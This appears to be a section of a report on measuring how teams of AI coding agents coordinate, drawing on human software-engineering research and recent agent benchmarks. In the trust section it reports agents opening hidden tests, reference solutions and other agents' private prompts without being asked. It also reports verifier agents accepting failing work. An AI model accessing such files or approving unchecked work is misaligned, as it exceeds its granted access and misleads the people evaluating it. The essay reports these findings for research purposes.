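An agent can also influence a teammate's code without editing it, by reviewing changes before they merge. Measures of ownership based on authorship don't count this influence. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) studied six releases of Qt and OpenStack, two large open-source systems, and found that between 67 and 86 percent of the developers who contributed to a module had written none of its changes. They contributed in other ways, such as review, where developers often suggest different solutions or provide updates to the code. The researchers therefore added measures of ownership that count review alone, or review and authorship together.

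For an agent team, the simplest version of this measure is the share of merged changes that at least one agent other than the author reviewed. As with edits, this figure is easy to inflate, because an agent can approve every change without comment and have no influence on the code. A better measure would count reviews that led to a change in the code or answered a specific question about how two parts fit together.

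The most useful reviewer is often an agent whose own code depends on the change. If the invoice agent reviews the price agent's pull request, it can see that the price calculation rounds once per order and compare this with its own code. An agent that works on the contact page would have no reason to notice the rounding. When an agent edits a teammate's file, the most useful reviewer is the file's owner, as in Office. Agents that run on the same model may overlook the same mistakes, though, so a review doesn't replace a test that compares the two totals.

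### Do agents own code in the same way?

Bird and colleagues gave two reasons to expect more failures in components with many minor contributors. A developer who seldom works on a component probably knows it less well and is more likely to make mistakes. Changes also become harder to check and coordinate as the number of contributors grows.

Lack of knowledge should be a smaller problem for agents than for people. An agent can easily read an entire file before each edit, and two agents on the same model have the same general skills. Researchers can't observe what a person knows about a file, so they use the person's share of past changes as a rough substitute. Agents often leave a log of the files they opened, so an observer can check whether the invoice agent read the price file and its tests before changing either.

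Reading a file doesn't tell an agent everything the file's author knew. Greiler and colleagues quote earlier research on developers' mental models of their code, which "are rarely permanently recorded". A human owner can still explain a year later why a price calculation rounds only once. An agent may lose that information when its session ends, unless it left a note or someone kept the log. *Agentic process evidence* points out that practices such as ownership and code review assume the author remains available for questions, and that no one is left to ask after an agent's session. In a new session, an agent that made 90 percent of the changes to a file may know no more about it than any other agent.

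The difficulty of coordinating many contributors probably carries over to agents. Eighty agents changing the same component can produce incompatible edits just as 80 people can, and much faster. The human evidence also gives some reason to think this is the more important of the two explanations, since the total number of contributors predicted faults nearly as well as the number of minor contributors. It would make sense to track how many agents change a component and pay less attention to whether one of them made most of the changes.

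Research on code ownership that includes AI agents is recent and mostly concerns how people and agents share work. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study of 508 agent-generated files in which humans made 83.2 percent of all commits. An agent might have written most of the lines in such a file and still do little to maintain it.

People who work with agents can also feel responsible for code they don't know well enough to change themselves. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students who had used agents to write software. Seventeen felt responsible for defects in the code, but six of those couldn't have modified it without the agent. Students who had read more of the agent's code tended to feel more ownership of it and to say they knew it better. The survey was small and relied on self-reports, but its results are consistent with the idea that reading code can provide some of the knowledge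 that once came from writing it.

Results for one agent may not hold for another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents with 4,027 by humans in the same repositories, and followed the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from each other than from humans. A threshold such as Bird and colleagues' 5 percent might therefore need adjusting for each model, if it is useful for agents at all.

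These studies don't show what happens when agents in a team edit each other's files. This should be easier to test with agents than it was with people. Microsoft could not develop Windows twice to compare results with and without small contributions from outsiders, but a researcher can give the same project to two teams of identical agents, forbid agents in one team from editing files they don't own, and compare how many interfaces fail.

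## How can one check that agents coordinated where their code required it?

An observer first has to work out which agents needed to coordinate. Researchers who study human software teams do the same to measure socio-technical congruence, which is the share of pairs with interdependent work that actually coordinated. Cataldo, Wagstrom, Herbsleb and Carley presented the method in *Identification of Coordination Requirements* (2006) and developed it further in 2008. Cataldo and Herbsleb then tested it on two large industrial projects in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013).

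### Calculating congruence

Suppose four agents work on the shop, each on one file. Agent 1 writes the price calculation, agent 2 the invoices, agent 3 the refunds and agent 4 the monthly tax report. An invoice has to match the price, a refund has to match the invoice, and the tax report has to subtract the refunds.

The calculation starts with two tables. One shows who works on which file, with a 1 if the agent has changed the file and a 0 if not. In this case agent 1 has a 1 for file 1 and a 0 for the rest, agent 2 has a 1 for file 2, and so on. The other shows which files depend on each other:

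| | File 1 (prices) | File 2 (invoices) | File 3 (refunds) | File 4 (tax report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| File 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| File 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| File 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 1s on the diagonal are there because two agents who change the same file also need to coordinate.

To find out whether agents i and j need to coordinate, we take every file f that i changed and every file g that j changed, and count the dependencies between them:

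need(i, j) = Σ work(i, f) × dependency(f, g) × work(j, g)

In matrix notation, this is the first table times the second, times the first with its rows and columns swapped. Since each agent here has one file, the result matches the dependency table. Three of the six possible pairs of agents need to coordinate: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4.

A further table records which pairs did coordinate, and congruence compares it with the needs:

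congruence = required pairs that coordinated ÷ required pairs

If only agents 1 and 2 exchanged anything, congruence is one third, even though Git reports no conflicts, every pull request can merge, and every agent's code sharing score is 0. The invoice matches the price, but no agent has made sure that a customer who returns an item gets back the amount on the invoice. If agents 1 and 4 also exchanged a hundred messages, congruence would still be one third, because their files don't depend on each other.

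If the four agents had unrelated tasks instead, there would be no required pairs, and the fraction would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. It is more accurate to report that the work required no coordination, because a score of 0 would penalize the team for working separately and a score of 1 would credit it for coordination it never had to do.

Wagstrom and Herbsleb, in *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, point out that a score for the whole team can leave its members unsure how their own communication affects it. They propose scores for individuals. A simple one is the share of an agent's required partners with whom it coordinated. Agent 1 then scores 1, agent 2 scores 0.5, and agents 3 and 4 score 0, which shows which agents missed required coordination.

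Wagstrom and Herbsleb also note that the original measure treats all links as equal, however much communication each one needs. As a result, congruence can fall when one agent makes a useful repair to another's file. Suppose agent 1 fixes a crash in the refund file. It now shares a file with agent 3 and has changed a file that agent 4's tax report depends on, so the number of required pairs rises from three to five. If nobody exchanges anything more, congruence falls from one third to one fifth, although the shop has improved. An observer could avoid this by leaving repairs and cosmetic changes out of the first table and keeping the edits that alter what other files can rely on.

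### Finding the dependencies

We made up the dependencies in the example, but in a real project somebody has to find them. Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021) used three methods in *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*. They looked for direct links in the code, such as a function in one file that calls a function in another, and for files that developers had changed together. They also compared the vocabulary of the files, assuming that files about the same subject are related.

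The table shows how each method would do on the shop's price and invoice files, depending on how the agents wrote the rounding code.

| Method | The invoice calls the price file's rounding function | Each file has its own rounding code |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the code | Finds the dependency | Misses it |
| Files changed together | Finds it if somebody has changed both files for one task | Same |
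| Shared vocabulary | Probably finds it, since both files mention tax and totals | Same |

Calls in the code are easy to extract and available from the first day. But the withdrawn shop is in the right-hand column, where there is no call, so an observer who relied on calls would conclude that the two agents had nothing to discuss.

Cataldo and Herbsleb preferred to identify dependencies by looking at which files change together. They had found that this predicted the need to coordinate significantly better than function calls did, presumably because it also captures links in meaning. But the method requires a history of changes. Their two projects had 39 and 65 months of data, while Anthropic's agent teams built their games in 12 hours.

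A worse problem with using this method on agents is that it finds fewer dependencies the more completely they have withdrawn. In a fully withdrawn team, each agent's pull requests contain only its own files, so two files with different owners never change together. The dependency table then contains no link between any two agents, and the team's tasks look independent.

Cataldo and Herbsleb partly avoided this because they grouped changes by modification request, a unit of work, such as a defect or a new feature, that several developers could share. An observer of an agent team could likewise group pull requests by the feature they serve. If the price agent and the invoice agent each changed their own file to add sales tax, the two files would count as changed together, even if the changes were in separate pull requests.

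Matching files by shared vocabulary would probably connect the two rounding rules, but it also connects files that have only words in common. For example, an "order" can be a purchase or the sequence in which a program sorts a list. Matching can also miss a dependency when two agents use different words for the same thing, which is quite likely if they never talked.

None of these methods finds every dependency, so it would make sense to combine them and then have a person or a model read the specification for any they missed. The check should be repeated, because dependencies change. In Cataldo and Herbsleb's projects, an engineer had 26 or 27 coordination needs in an average month, of which three to five were new. Agents write code much faster than people, so their dependencies may change within hours.

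### Deciding what counts as coordination

Cataldo and Herbsleb counted two developers as coordinating if they belonged to the same team, worked at the same location, both commented on the modification request, or discussed it in the company's chat channels. To identify the chat discussions, three readers who didn't know the research questions went through the logs. When all three read the same sample, they agreed on 98.2 percent of the resulting networks.

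Being in the same team or building is only an opportunity to coordinate, but it is a reasonable proxy for coordination between people, because colleagues who share an office talk in ways that leave no record. This proxy would be useless for agents like those in the game project, who could all use the same forum, because every pair would count as coordinating and congruence would always be 1.

Counting only messages has the opposite fault of missing coordination that happens without them. *Coordination without discussion?* describes open-source developers who built software together without seeming to communicate explicitly. It suggests that they coordinated through the traces their work left in shared files, a process known as stigmergy. An invoice agent that reads the price file and follows its rounding rule has coordinated in this way, but a count of messages would show the pair as a gap.

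### Results for human teams

Cataldo and Herbsleb studied a data storage product with 114 developers at three locations, and car software with 380 developers at eight sites in Europe and India. In both projects, files tended to have fewer failures if the developers who needed to coordinate were on the same team.

In the storage project, the estimated probability that a file would fail was 18.6 percent lower at the highest observed congruence (0.421) than at the lowest (0.156). In the car project, it was only 7.6 percent lower, even though congruence ranged much more widely, from 0.009 to 0.891. These estimates account for a file's size and number of dependencies, among other things.

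Developers also finished modification requests sooner when congruence was higher. Each measure of congruence had a fairly small effect by itself, but together they were the second most important factor in the storage project and the third in the car project, behind the developers' experience.

In the storage project, chat and comments mattered as well as team membership. Just 18 developers made half of the changes, and over time they became quite effective at coordinating through these channels. The other developers never reached high congruence through them. It is hard to tell from this whether coordinating made the 18 productive or whether skilled developers are better at knowing whom to ask.

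Other researchers have found less benefit from congruence. Kwan, Schröter and Damian (2011), in *Does Socio-Technical Congruence Have an Effect on Software Build Success?*, studied IBM's Rational Team Concert, a project with 151 developers at seven sites. They examined the success of its builds, the processes that turn the project's code into a working program. Congruence was related to success only for certain types of build, and in some situations higher congruence went with a lower success rate. Many builds with a congruence of zero succeeded. The gaps between the coordination developers needed and the coordination on record were larger in successful builds than in failed ones.

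One possible explanation is that people talk more when something is going wrong. A difficult build would then produce both more messages and more failures, even if the messages helped.

Mauerer and colleagues found no link between software quality and whether developers communicated when their work overlapped. They studied 25 open-source projects in three-month periods. For each pair of developers who changed the same file or two dependent files, they checked whether the two had communicated by email or in the project's issue tracker. They then compared the results with two measures of quality, the number of bugs in each file and the amount of code that changed. The result was the same for all 18 combinations of these two measures with three ways to find dependencies and three ways to record communication.

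The communication patterns in these projects were very unlikely to be random, so the measure reflected something real about how developers worked. But open-source developers can read all of each other's code, and many may have done that instead of emailing. The industrial results also depend heavily on team membership, which Mauerer and colleagues didn't measure. So the studies may disagree partly because they recorded different things.

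The evidence from human teams suggests that congruence is useful for finding places where agents may have failed to coordinate, but that we should be wary of using it to grade a team. If two agents' code required them to coordinate and there is no record of contact between them, that pair is worth checking. But a team with a congruence of 0.8 hasn't necessarily written better software than one with 0.5.

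### A timed record of agents and files

Agents leave a much fuller record of their work than people do. Destefanis and Aste of University College London used the logs of 1,902 runs to reconstruct how teams of coding agents worked together (*When Agents Coordinate*, 2026). They represent each run as a network whose points are agents and files. A message is an arrow from one agent to another, a write from an agent to a file, and a read from a file to an agent. Every arrow has a time, a size and an estimated number of tokens used.

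This treats reading a colleague's file the same as receiving a message. The timing of each contact also matters, and a simple count of contacts would miss it. If the invoice agent reads the price file before writing its own rounding code, it can follow the rule it finds there. If it reads the file only after finishing, or if the price agent changes the rule an hour later, the contact may have settled nothing.

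The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and worked on two kinds of task. In the distributed task, the researchers split the specification of one Python function into four parts (its inputs and outputs, the rules for valid orders, the discounts, and the sorting of the results) and divided them among the agents without telling them who had which part. In the chained task, data passed through four steps, and each agent was responsible for one or more consecutive steps. Each agent knew its own steps in detail and the name of the step before them, but not how long the chain was or what the other steps did.

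Destefanis and Aste varied team size from one to eight agents. Teams either had no designated coordinator or had one agent whose prompt named it the coordinator. The rules forbade, allowed or required coordination through files. The researchers ran most combinations ten times, and a run succeeded only if the code passed every test in a fixed set.

The agents' contacts broadly followed the structure of the work. The researchers counted two agents as partners if at least one of them had sent two or more messages to the other. In teams of eight, agents averaged 5.5 partners in the distributed task, where every agent needed information from all the others, and 3.0 in the chained task.

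The number of messages was a poor measure of how much communication the work needed. In one set of runs on the distributed task, it rose from 6 per run with two agents to 71 with eight, and every run passed at both sizes. The specification had only four parts, so four of the eight agents had none. These four sent 62 percent of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything.

Naming a coordinator made no reliable difference to success. Messages didn't concentrate on the named agent, so it wasn't acting as a coordinator in practice. The CEO prompt in Anthropic's game project similarly made little difference.

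In larger teams, congruence can depend heavily on how we count messages. In a longer chain with sixteen steps and sixteen agents, all 20 runs passed when the agents could use files as they liked, but in 12 of those runs the agents sent messages only to the whole team. Congruence in those 12 runs is 0 if we count only messages to a named agent. If we instead count a message to the whole team as contact with everyone, congruence is 1 once each agent has sent one, whatever the messages were about. We can't learn much from either number about whether neighbours in the chain understood each other.

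Files can also replace most messages. In later runs with eight agents and a planted disagreement about the rules, teams sent 134 messages per run when they could use files as they liked and 26 when they had to coordinate through files. Four fifths of the runs passed in both cases. In another test, one step of a chain needed a value set further away in the chain. The agents wrote the value into a file, though the researchers had expected them to announce it to the whole team more often.

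### The eight-step chain

Destefanis and Aste also built an eight-step chain that calculates invoices, and it failed in a way that congruence wouldn't detect. Step 7 calculates the tax, with instructions to pass it on unrounded. Step 8 formats the finished invoices, with instructions to round every figure once, at the end.

| Agents | Steps per agent | Who had steps 7 and 8 | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
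| 2 | 4 | One agent | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | 2 | One agent | 9 of 10 |
| 8 | 1 | Two agents | 0 of 10 |

With two or four agents, the same agent had both instructions and could see how they fit together. With eight, two agents each had one of the instructions, and so only half of the rule. All ten runs failed at this point, on whether to round at each step or once at the end.

The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs, and these teams sent more messages than the teams of four, so they didn't fail for lack of communication. Each agent's own step was correct and the finished program ran, so neither agent had an obvious sign that anything was wrong.

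An eight-step chain with one agent per step has seven required pairs. If every pair of neighbours exchanged messages, congruence would be 1, but the invoices would still be wrong. Congruence measures whether agents whose work depended on each other were in contact about it, not whether they agreed. The Jinja2 agents in CooperBench had much the same problem when they exchanged ten messages without confirming a default.

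For each required pair, an observer needs to know what the agents decided as well as whether they talked. One sign of a decision is a written rule that both agents refer to, such as "step 7 passes on unrounded tax", along with code on both sides that follows it. It doesn't qualify if the agents mention rounding and then change the subject. Checking this takes more work than counting messages, but only the required pairs need it, which in the eight-agent chain means 7 pairs out of 28.

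Destefanis and Aste conclude that every interface needs an owner, as Lyu and colleagues did after their Lua interpreter failed. To find the cause of the failure, the researchers had to examine the network of messages and files and also read the specification and the agents' transcripts. The network showed that the faulty connection lay between two owners, and an observer could have listed such connections before the run began.

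A chain can pass even when each agent handles only one step, as the sixteen-agent chain did every time. The eight-step chain failed because one rule was divided between two agents. However, ten failures out of ten is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 30 percent.

### How far to trust these results

The agents in the main runs could open files that the researchers had meant to keep from them. They opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and the reference solution in 77, although no prompt had suggested it. In 129 runs, an agent opened another agent's private prompt. This matters most for checking coordination, because an agent that reads another agent's instructions can learn about an interface without asking.

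Destefanis and Aste repeated part of the experiment with dummy files in place of the real ones. In 80 percent of these 244 runs, an agent still opened the dummy test file. The results for coordinators and for files still held, but the new runs covered only the distributed task with eight agents, not the eight-step chain. Access to the tests should have made the chain easier to pass, so it is unlikely to explain ten failures in a row.

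The access also distorted the measurements. In one set of runs, teams of eight read files an average of 39 times per run, but only about 15 of those reads were in the team's own workspace. Most of the others were of the tests, the solution and files from other runs. Counting reads as coordination therefore requires checking which files the agents read. The logs also missed files that agents opened through the command line, so a pair of agents with no recorded contact may have had some.

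Repeated runs also differed a lot. The researchers ran every flat team configuration in two separate batches, with the same prompts and model. The batches agreed closely on the chained task, but on the distributed task the number of messages differed clearly in 13 of 27 configurations. In the most extreme case, teams sent 31 messages per run in one batch and 2 in the other.

This affects conclusions about larger teams. Destefanis and Aste use an exponent to describe how the number of messages grows with team size. With an exponent of 1, doubling the team doubles the messages, and with an exponent of 2 it quadruples them. On the distributed task the exponent was 1.76 in one batch and 2.44 in the other, so going from two agents to eight would multiply the messages by about 11 and about 29 respectively.

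A single run is weak evidence of how a given kind of team coordinates, especially if the task lets the agents organise themselves. Even with ten runs, the success rate has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

The study also used one model and short, artificial Python tasks. The researchers don't expect the exact numbers to carry over to other settings, and a newer model might well settle the rounding rule. They knew where every dependency in the chain was because they had put it there, but anyone checking a real project may have to find the dependencies first.

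Whether a run succeeded was a weak sign of how well its agents coordinated. Runs with more messages and writes failed more often, and runs with more reads succeeded more often, but these counts together explained only about a tenth of the differences in outcome between runs. As with the IBM builds, some of the extra messages may have been attempts to fix a run that was already going wrong.

### Measuring reliance in the work itself

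An observer can check whether one agent's work made use of another's, rather than look for contact. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) did this in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The agents, which were not language models, had learned to play through trial and error, mostly for a reward based on how much soup the team delivered. They were supposed to cooperate with partners they had never met.

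Biswas and colleagues count an interdependence whenever one player's action enables a later action by the other. If one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, that is one interdependence. It is constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players didn't just pass it back and forth.

The layout of one kitchen forced the players to pass things to each other. In a second kitchen, either player could make soup alone. There, two copies of an agent called COLE earned a reward of 120, the same as two copies of another agent called HSP. But the COLE pairs averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies, while the HSP pairs averaged 1.82. The reward was the same for a team that worked together and one whose members mostly cooked side by side.

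The agents also played with human partners. The reward correlated strongly with the number of constructive interdependencies (0.81) in the kitchen that required cooperation, but only weakly (0.19) in the one that didn't. A team's results are therefore good evidence of cooperation only if the task can't be done without it.

The agents often ignored their partners' attempts to cooperate. When cooperation was optional, between 70 and 98 percent of the human players' attempts led to nothing, depending on the agent. When it was necessary, about 40 percent did. It would also be useful to count how often one coding agent asks another about an interface, or offers a shared function, and gets no response.

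In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive interdependencies to the agents' training. The agents produced more of these interdependencies and earned about as much from soup as before. This suggests that the training reward can change how much agents rely on each other, at least in a simple game. Such a reward could also encourage pointless handovers, because agents can pass an onion across the counter unnecessarily and still use it in the soup.

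In a software project, the equivalent of the onion is a function or piece of data that one agent produces and another agent's code uses. If the invoice agent's code calls the price agent's rounding function, and the finished shop still contains that call, the invoice agent has relied on the price agent's work. An observer can count such cases in the final code.

A low count is harder to interpret, because the contact page and the invoice in the withdrawn shop would both have a count of zero. To tell them apart, the observer still needs to know that an invoice has to match the price, a requirement that isn't written anywhere in the code.

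## Does the agents' work function once it is joined?

An integration test runs two or more parts of a program together and checks the result, so a project can use one to check that an invoice matches the price. The tests agents write for their own parts don't check this. In the withdrawn shop, each agent built its own rounding rule into both its code and its test, so both tests pass even though the totals differ.

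### Late integration at Lucent

An agent often has to test its part before a teammate has written the part it depends on. It then writes a stand-in, a few lines of code that return what the agent expects the teammate's part to return. If the agent expects the wrong thing, the stand-in has the same error, and the test passes anyway.

Herbsleb and Grinter (1999), in *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, describe how this happened to human developers in a division of Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. The division was building a product at two sites, in Britain and Germany. It had divided the program so that no component was split between the sites, and each site managed its own changes. This worked well at first, because developers quickly got their changes into the local version.

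The interface specifications showed the order of messages between components but left out details such as the type of each message and how fast a component had to be. Developers made their own assumptions about these and wrote simulators to stand in for the components they didn't have. Their tests passed, and they discovered that their assumptions conflicted only when they first tried to make the real components work together. Integration became the hardest part of the project. By then, a version that worked at one site would not compile at the other. Both sites sometimes fixed the same fault separately, which usually created new faults.

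Developers found some of the conflicts earlier. In one case, two colleagues happened to talk and discovered they had made contradictory assumptions about which circuit board would hold a certain chip. They settled it in minutes, but neither had known to ask about it. Other developers foresaw a conflict and agreed on the details informally, usually without writing them down. Testers who didn't know about one such agreement, that a component would check all the data it sent to another, filed a series of mistaken bug reports.

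The study is based on 18 interviews at one company. The two sites also differed in language, culture and working hours, so the division of the code wasn't the only cause of their problems. But agents have even fewer chance conversations than developers at separate sites, and they can write stand-ins just as easily.

### A test that neither part can pass alone

ParallACT, a benchmark by Mediratta and colleagues, has 155 pairs of coding tasks, 70 of which are complementary. Each task has a reference solution, a change known to be correct. A complementary pair is included only if its integration test fails when only one of the two reference solutions is applied and passes when both are.

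One pair of tasks concerns Vuls, a program that matches devices against databases of security flaws. One task is to make Vuls recognise FortiSwitch network hardware, and the other is to make it choose the right software names for whatever hardware it has recognised. The integration test gives Vuls the model name and software version of a FortiSwitch, and passes only if Vuls returns exactly three entries, one for the hardware and two for the software. Vuls lists no software if the hardware code is missing, and with only the hardware code it lists the hardware correctly but gives the software an outdated name.

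When two Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on this pair without knowing about each other, the software agent wrote its own code to recognise the hardware. The two changes conflicted, and keeping both would have listed the device twice. When the agents knew about each other, the combined program passed.

For the shop, the integration test could order ten sessions, read the total on the price page, produce the invoice and check that both amounts are £135.72. A test that orders only one or two sessions would pass even in the withdrawn shop, because both rounding rules give the same total for those orders. The totals first differ at three sessions, where the price page shows £40.72 and the invoice £40.71.

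Almost any integration test fails when a part is missing, so it makes sense to also try the test with a mismatched part. If the test still passes when the invoice code rounds each session, it doesn't check the rounding rule.

Another agent's approval is a poor substitute for running the code. *TeamBench* (2026) tested 13 models in teams with separate roles and found that the agents assigned to verify the work accepted many submissions that failed.

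The other 85 pairs in ParallACT are contradictory, like the collision in the shop. Each reference solution must pass its own tests when applied alone, but a simple combination of the two must fail. Each pair must also have a separate solution that passes both sets of tests, which shows that the pair is solvable.

In one contradictory pair of tasks, both tasks change a function that checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. One task makes the rules stricter, for example by rejecting accented letters. The other adds an option to accept names with dots. A joint solution has to apply the stricter rules to each part of a dotted name. A single Opus 4.8 agent managed this, but every pair of agents that worked in parallel failed.

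### One agent, two agents and a hand-off

The first task in each ParallACT pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing coding benchmark. The researchers wrote 27 of the second tasks, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the other 128, and checked every pair by hand. The tasks are meant to represent requests from two developers who don't know about each other, so neither description mentions the other task.

Opus 4.8 attempted 35 complementary and 50 contradictory pairs. The table shows how many pairs passed and how many tokens the agents used compared with a single agent that had both tasks, with each type of token weighted by its approximate price.

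| Arrangement | Complementary passed | Cost | Contradictory passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 86% | 1.00 | 62% | 1.00 |
| A lead agent with both tasks and two helpers | 77% | 1.18 | 58% | 1.58 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 77% | 1.12 | 54% | 1.18 |
| Two agents taking two turns each | 80% | 1.49 | 50% | 1.88 |
| Two in parallel, unaware of each other | 57% | 1.14 | 16% | 1.17 |
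| Two in parallel, aware of each other | 60% | 1.21 | 26% | 1.14 |
| The same, with messages | 63% | 1.43 | 20% | 1.42 |
| The same, with messages at set points | 71% | 1.43 | 22% | 1.63 |
| Two in parallel, with messages and each other's task | 83% | 1.31 | 56% | 2.74 |

The scoring was generous to the parallel agents. The researchers combined each pair's changes in three ways (applying both sets of edits, merging with Git, and using a small model to resolve conflicts) and counted the pair as passing if any of the three results worked.

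Simply telling the agents about each other made no significant difference. Messages helped somewhat when the agents had to announce their plans and compare them before continuing. In the best messaging arrangement, each agent had its own inbox, and the agents passed 77 percent of complementary pairs and 32 percent of contradictory pairs. They did significantly better on contradictory pairs than agents that didn't know about each other. This arrangement cost more than twice as much as a single agent. Luck may account for part of the gain, because this was the best of four arrangements.

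On contradictory pairs, a single hand-off worked much better than working in parallel and cost about the same. The second agent can read the finished code and build on it. Giving each agent another turn raised the cost without clearly improving the result. Mediratta and colleagues point out that turn-taking is impractical for a large team, because the last of 100 agents would have to wait for 99 others. But only agents whose parts depend on each other need to take turns. In the four-agent shop, only the agents in the chain from prices to the tax report would have to wait, and an agent working on the contact page could start immediately.

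Agents that knew each other's task did nearly as well as a single agent. However, they were also told in their prompt that both sets of changes would be merged and that both tasks had to work afterwards. The other parallel agents weren't told this, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from knowing each other's task and how much from knowing the goal.

The researchers also tested three open-weight models, each in two coding tools, on all 155 pairs. On average, single agents passed 72 percent of the complementary pairs and 60 percent of the contradictory ones, compared with 53 and 19 percent for parallel agents that didn't know about each other. One hand-off brought the pass rates back to 71 and 60 percent.

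In another version of the experiment, each Opus 4.8 agent could run the tests for its own task while it worked. In 49 of the 50 contradictory pairs, both agents' changes passed their own tests. The combined code passed in only 19. A single agent that could run both sets of tests succeeded on 49.

### Why the combined code failed

The researchers read every failed run from single and parallel Opus 4.8 agents. In 92 percent of the single agent's failures, its code didn't do what the tests required, for example because it put the logic in the wrong function. Parallel agents more often wrote parts that worked separately but not together.

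In 58 percent of the parallel agents' failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's change passed its own tests but no combination passed the joint tests. Nearly all of these cases also produced a merge conflict, so a conflict count would have detected them. In 53 percent of the failures on complementary pairs, the changes merged cleanly but the interface didn't match, so a conflict count would have recorded most of the failures on these pairs as successes.

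The agents usually talked about the right subject. On contradictory pairs, they discussed their shared code in 88 percent of conversations and reached a concrete agreement in 59 percent. On complementary pairs, the figures were 76 and 74 percent. But agents often read messages too late to use them. About a third of the messages were never read, and only about a fifth were read before the recipient's first edit. The agents mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work.

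Agreement didn't guarantee a working result either. When agents on contradictory pairs agreed, their changes still conflicted in 61 percent of runs, and only 19 percent of those runs passed. Sometimes both agents wrote the agreed design but used different variable names or quotation marks, which Git treats as a conflict. In other cases, each agent left the other to combine the changes.

In other runs, agents agreed on a correct joint design but then avoided the contested code entirely, so the interface they had agreed on never made it into the code. An observer who counted messages and agreements would conclude that they had coordinated, and one who counted conflicts might find none. Mediratta and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

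Paliskara and colleagues found that agents also failed to act on what they knew in a simulated clinic, where they had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. In some scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 agents failed to book one of these patients in time, some agent eventually had all the facts in 80 percent of cases. The team's success rate across all scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent when agents were instructed to book the patient before ending the call, to act on information from other callers and not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit. Coding agents might benefit from a similar instruction to implement what they agree on and test the combined result before they stop.

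Assigning an owner also seems to help. When agents on contradictory pairs knew each other's task, they named an owner for the contested code in 85 percent of conversations. Of those runs, 61 percent passed, compared with 29 percent of runs without an owner. In 15 percent of runs, one agent did both tasks and the other did neither. Code sharing would be zero in such a run, even if the program worked.

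### When agents overwrite each other

Agents that edit the same code can also delete each other's work. The researchers counted a hand-off as an overwrite when an agent removed at least half of the lines the other had just added. Overwrites occurred in 23 percent of hand-offs on contradictory pairs and 5 percent on complementary ones. In sequential runs with an overwrite, the first agent's task passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent in runs without one, and joint success was 26 percent instead of 55 percent.

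Mediratta and colleagues found that letting agents see an edit history of who had changed what doubled the share of hand-offs with an overwrite, from 15 to 30 percent. They had expected it to make agents preserve more of each other's work. When agents took several turns, access to the history also raised the share of runs in which one agent restored lines that the other had removed, from 15 to 39 percent.

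The agents' transcripts suggest a reason. An agent that could see the history often mistook its partner's edits for a failed attempt at its own task and replaced them. An agent without the history sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it. The history also made it easy for agents to restore their own earlier versions.

Access to the history didn't significantly change how many pairs Opus 4.8 completed after one hand-off. For the open-weight models, success on contradictory pairs fell from 60 to 53 percent. Overwriting is measured from the code's text, so an agent that rewrites a function without changing what it does can be counted as overwriting it. Still, these runs show that shared editing can do harm that a code sharing score or merge rate wouldn't reveal. The history might do less damage if it included the task behind each change, so that an agent could see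 that its partner was working on something else.

### Measures for a real project

Joint success is the share of combined versions that pass the tests for every agent's part and for the interfaces between them. ParallACT scores complementary pairs only on the integration test. A project should also rerun the tests for each part, because combining two changes can break something that worked before.

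The solo baseline is the score of one agent that does all the tasks the team divided. It is needed because a low team score may only mean that the tasks are hard. One agent given both tasks failed 38 percent of the contradictory pairs, even though it had no one to coordinate with. For Opus 4.8, the gap between a single agent and two unaware agents was 29 percentage points on complementary pairs and 46 on contradictory ones.

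The comparison also has to include cost. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark, alone and in teams, at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as one agent, and only one of the four differences in score between teams and single agents was statistically significant. What the score covers also matters. When Paliskara and colleagues tested agents against a release deadline, the score reflected which changes merged in time, not whether they fit together.

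To isolate the failures that agents' own tests can't catch, a project can calculate:

failures only after combining = combined versions that fail, although every part passed its own tests ÷ all combined versions whose parts passed their own tests

In the experiment where each agent could run its own tests, this rate was at least 30 out of 49, or 61 percent. The measure depends on how good the agents' own tests are. If those tests miss a fault inside one part, the fault will look like a problem with the interface.

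The Lucent project also shows why it matters how long a team waits before first running its parts together. We can measure this delay for each interface, from when both parts can run until the first test that uses both. If the price code can run by ten o'clock and the invoice code by eleven, but nobody tests them together until five, the delay is six hours. Agents can write a lot of code in that time, and any of it may rely on the wrong rule, so it is also useful to count the changes merged during the delay.

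The last measure is repair work after merging, the share of the team's total effort spent making the merged parts fit. If a team uses 2 million of its 10 million tokens to fix mismatches, the share is 20 percent. A low share is good only if the combined program works. In the withdrawn shop it would be zero, because nobody has noticed the two pence. A high share early in a project may only mean that the team tests its interfaces early, but a high share near the end is more worrying.

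### What joint tests can miss

ParallACT doesn't show how often agents' work fails in ordinary projects, because Mediratta and colleagues chose pairs that require coordination. It includes only 35 complementary pairs, so a pass rate of 57 percent has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Anthropic's models released since Opus 4.8 may do better.

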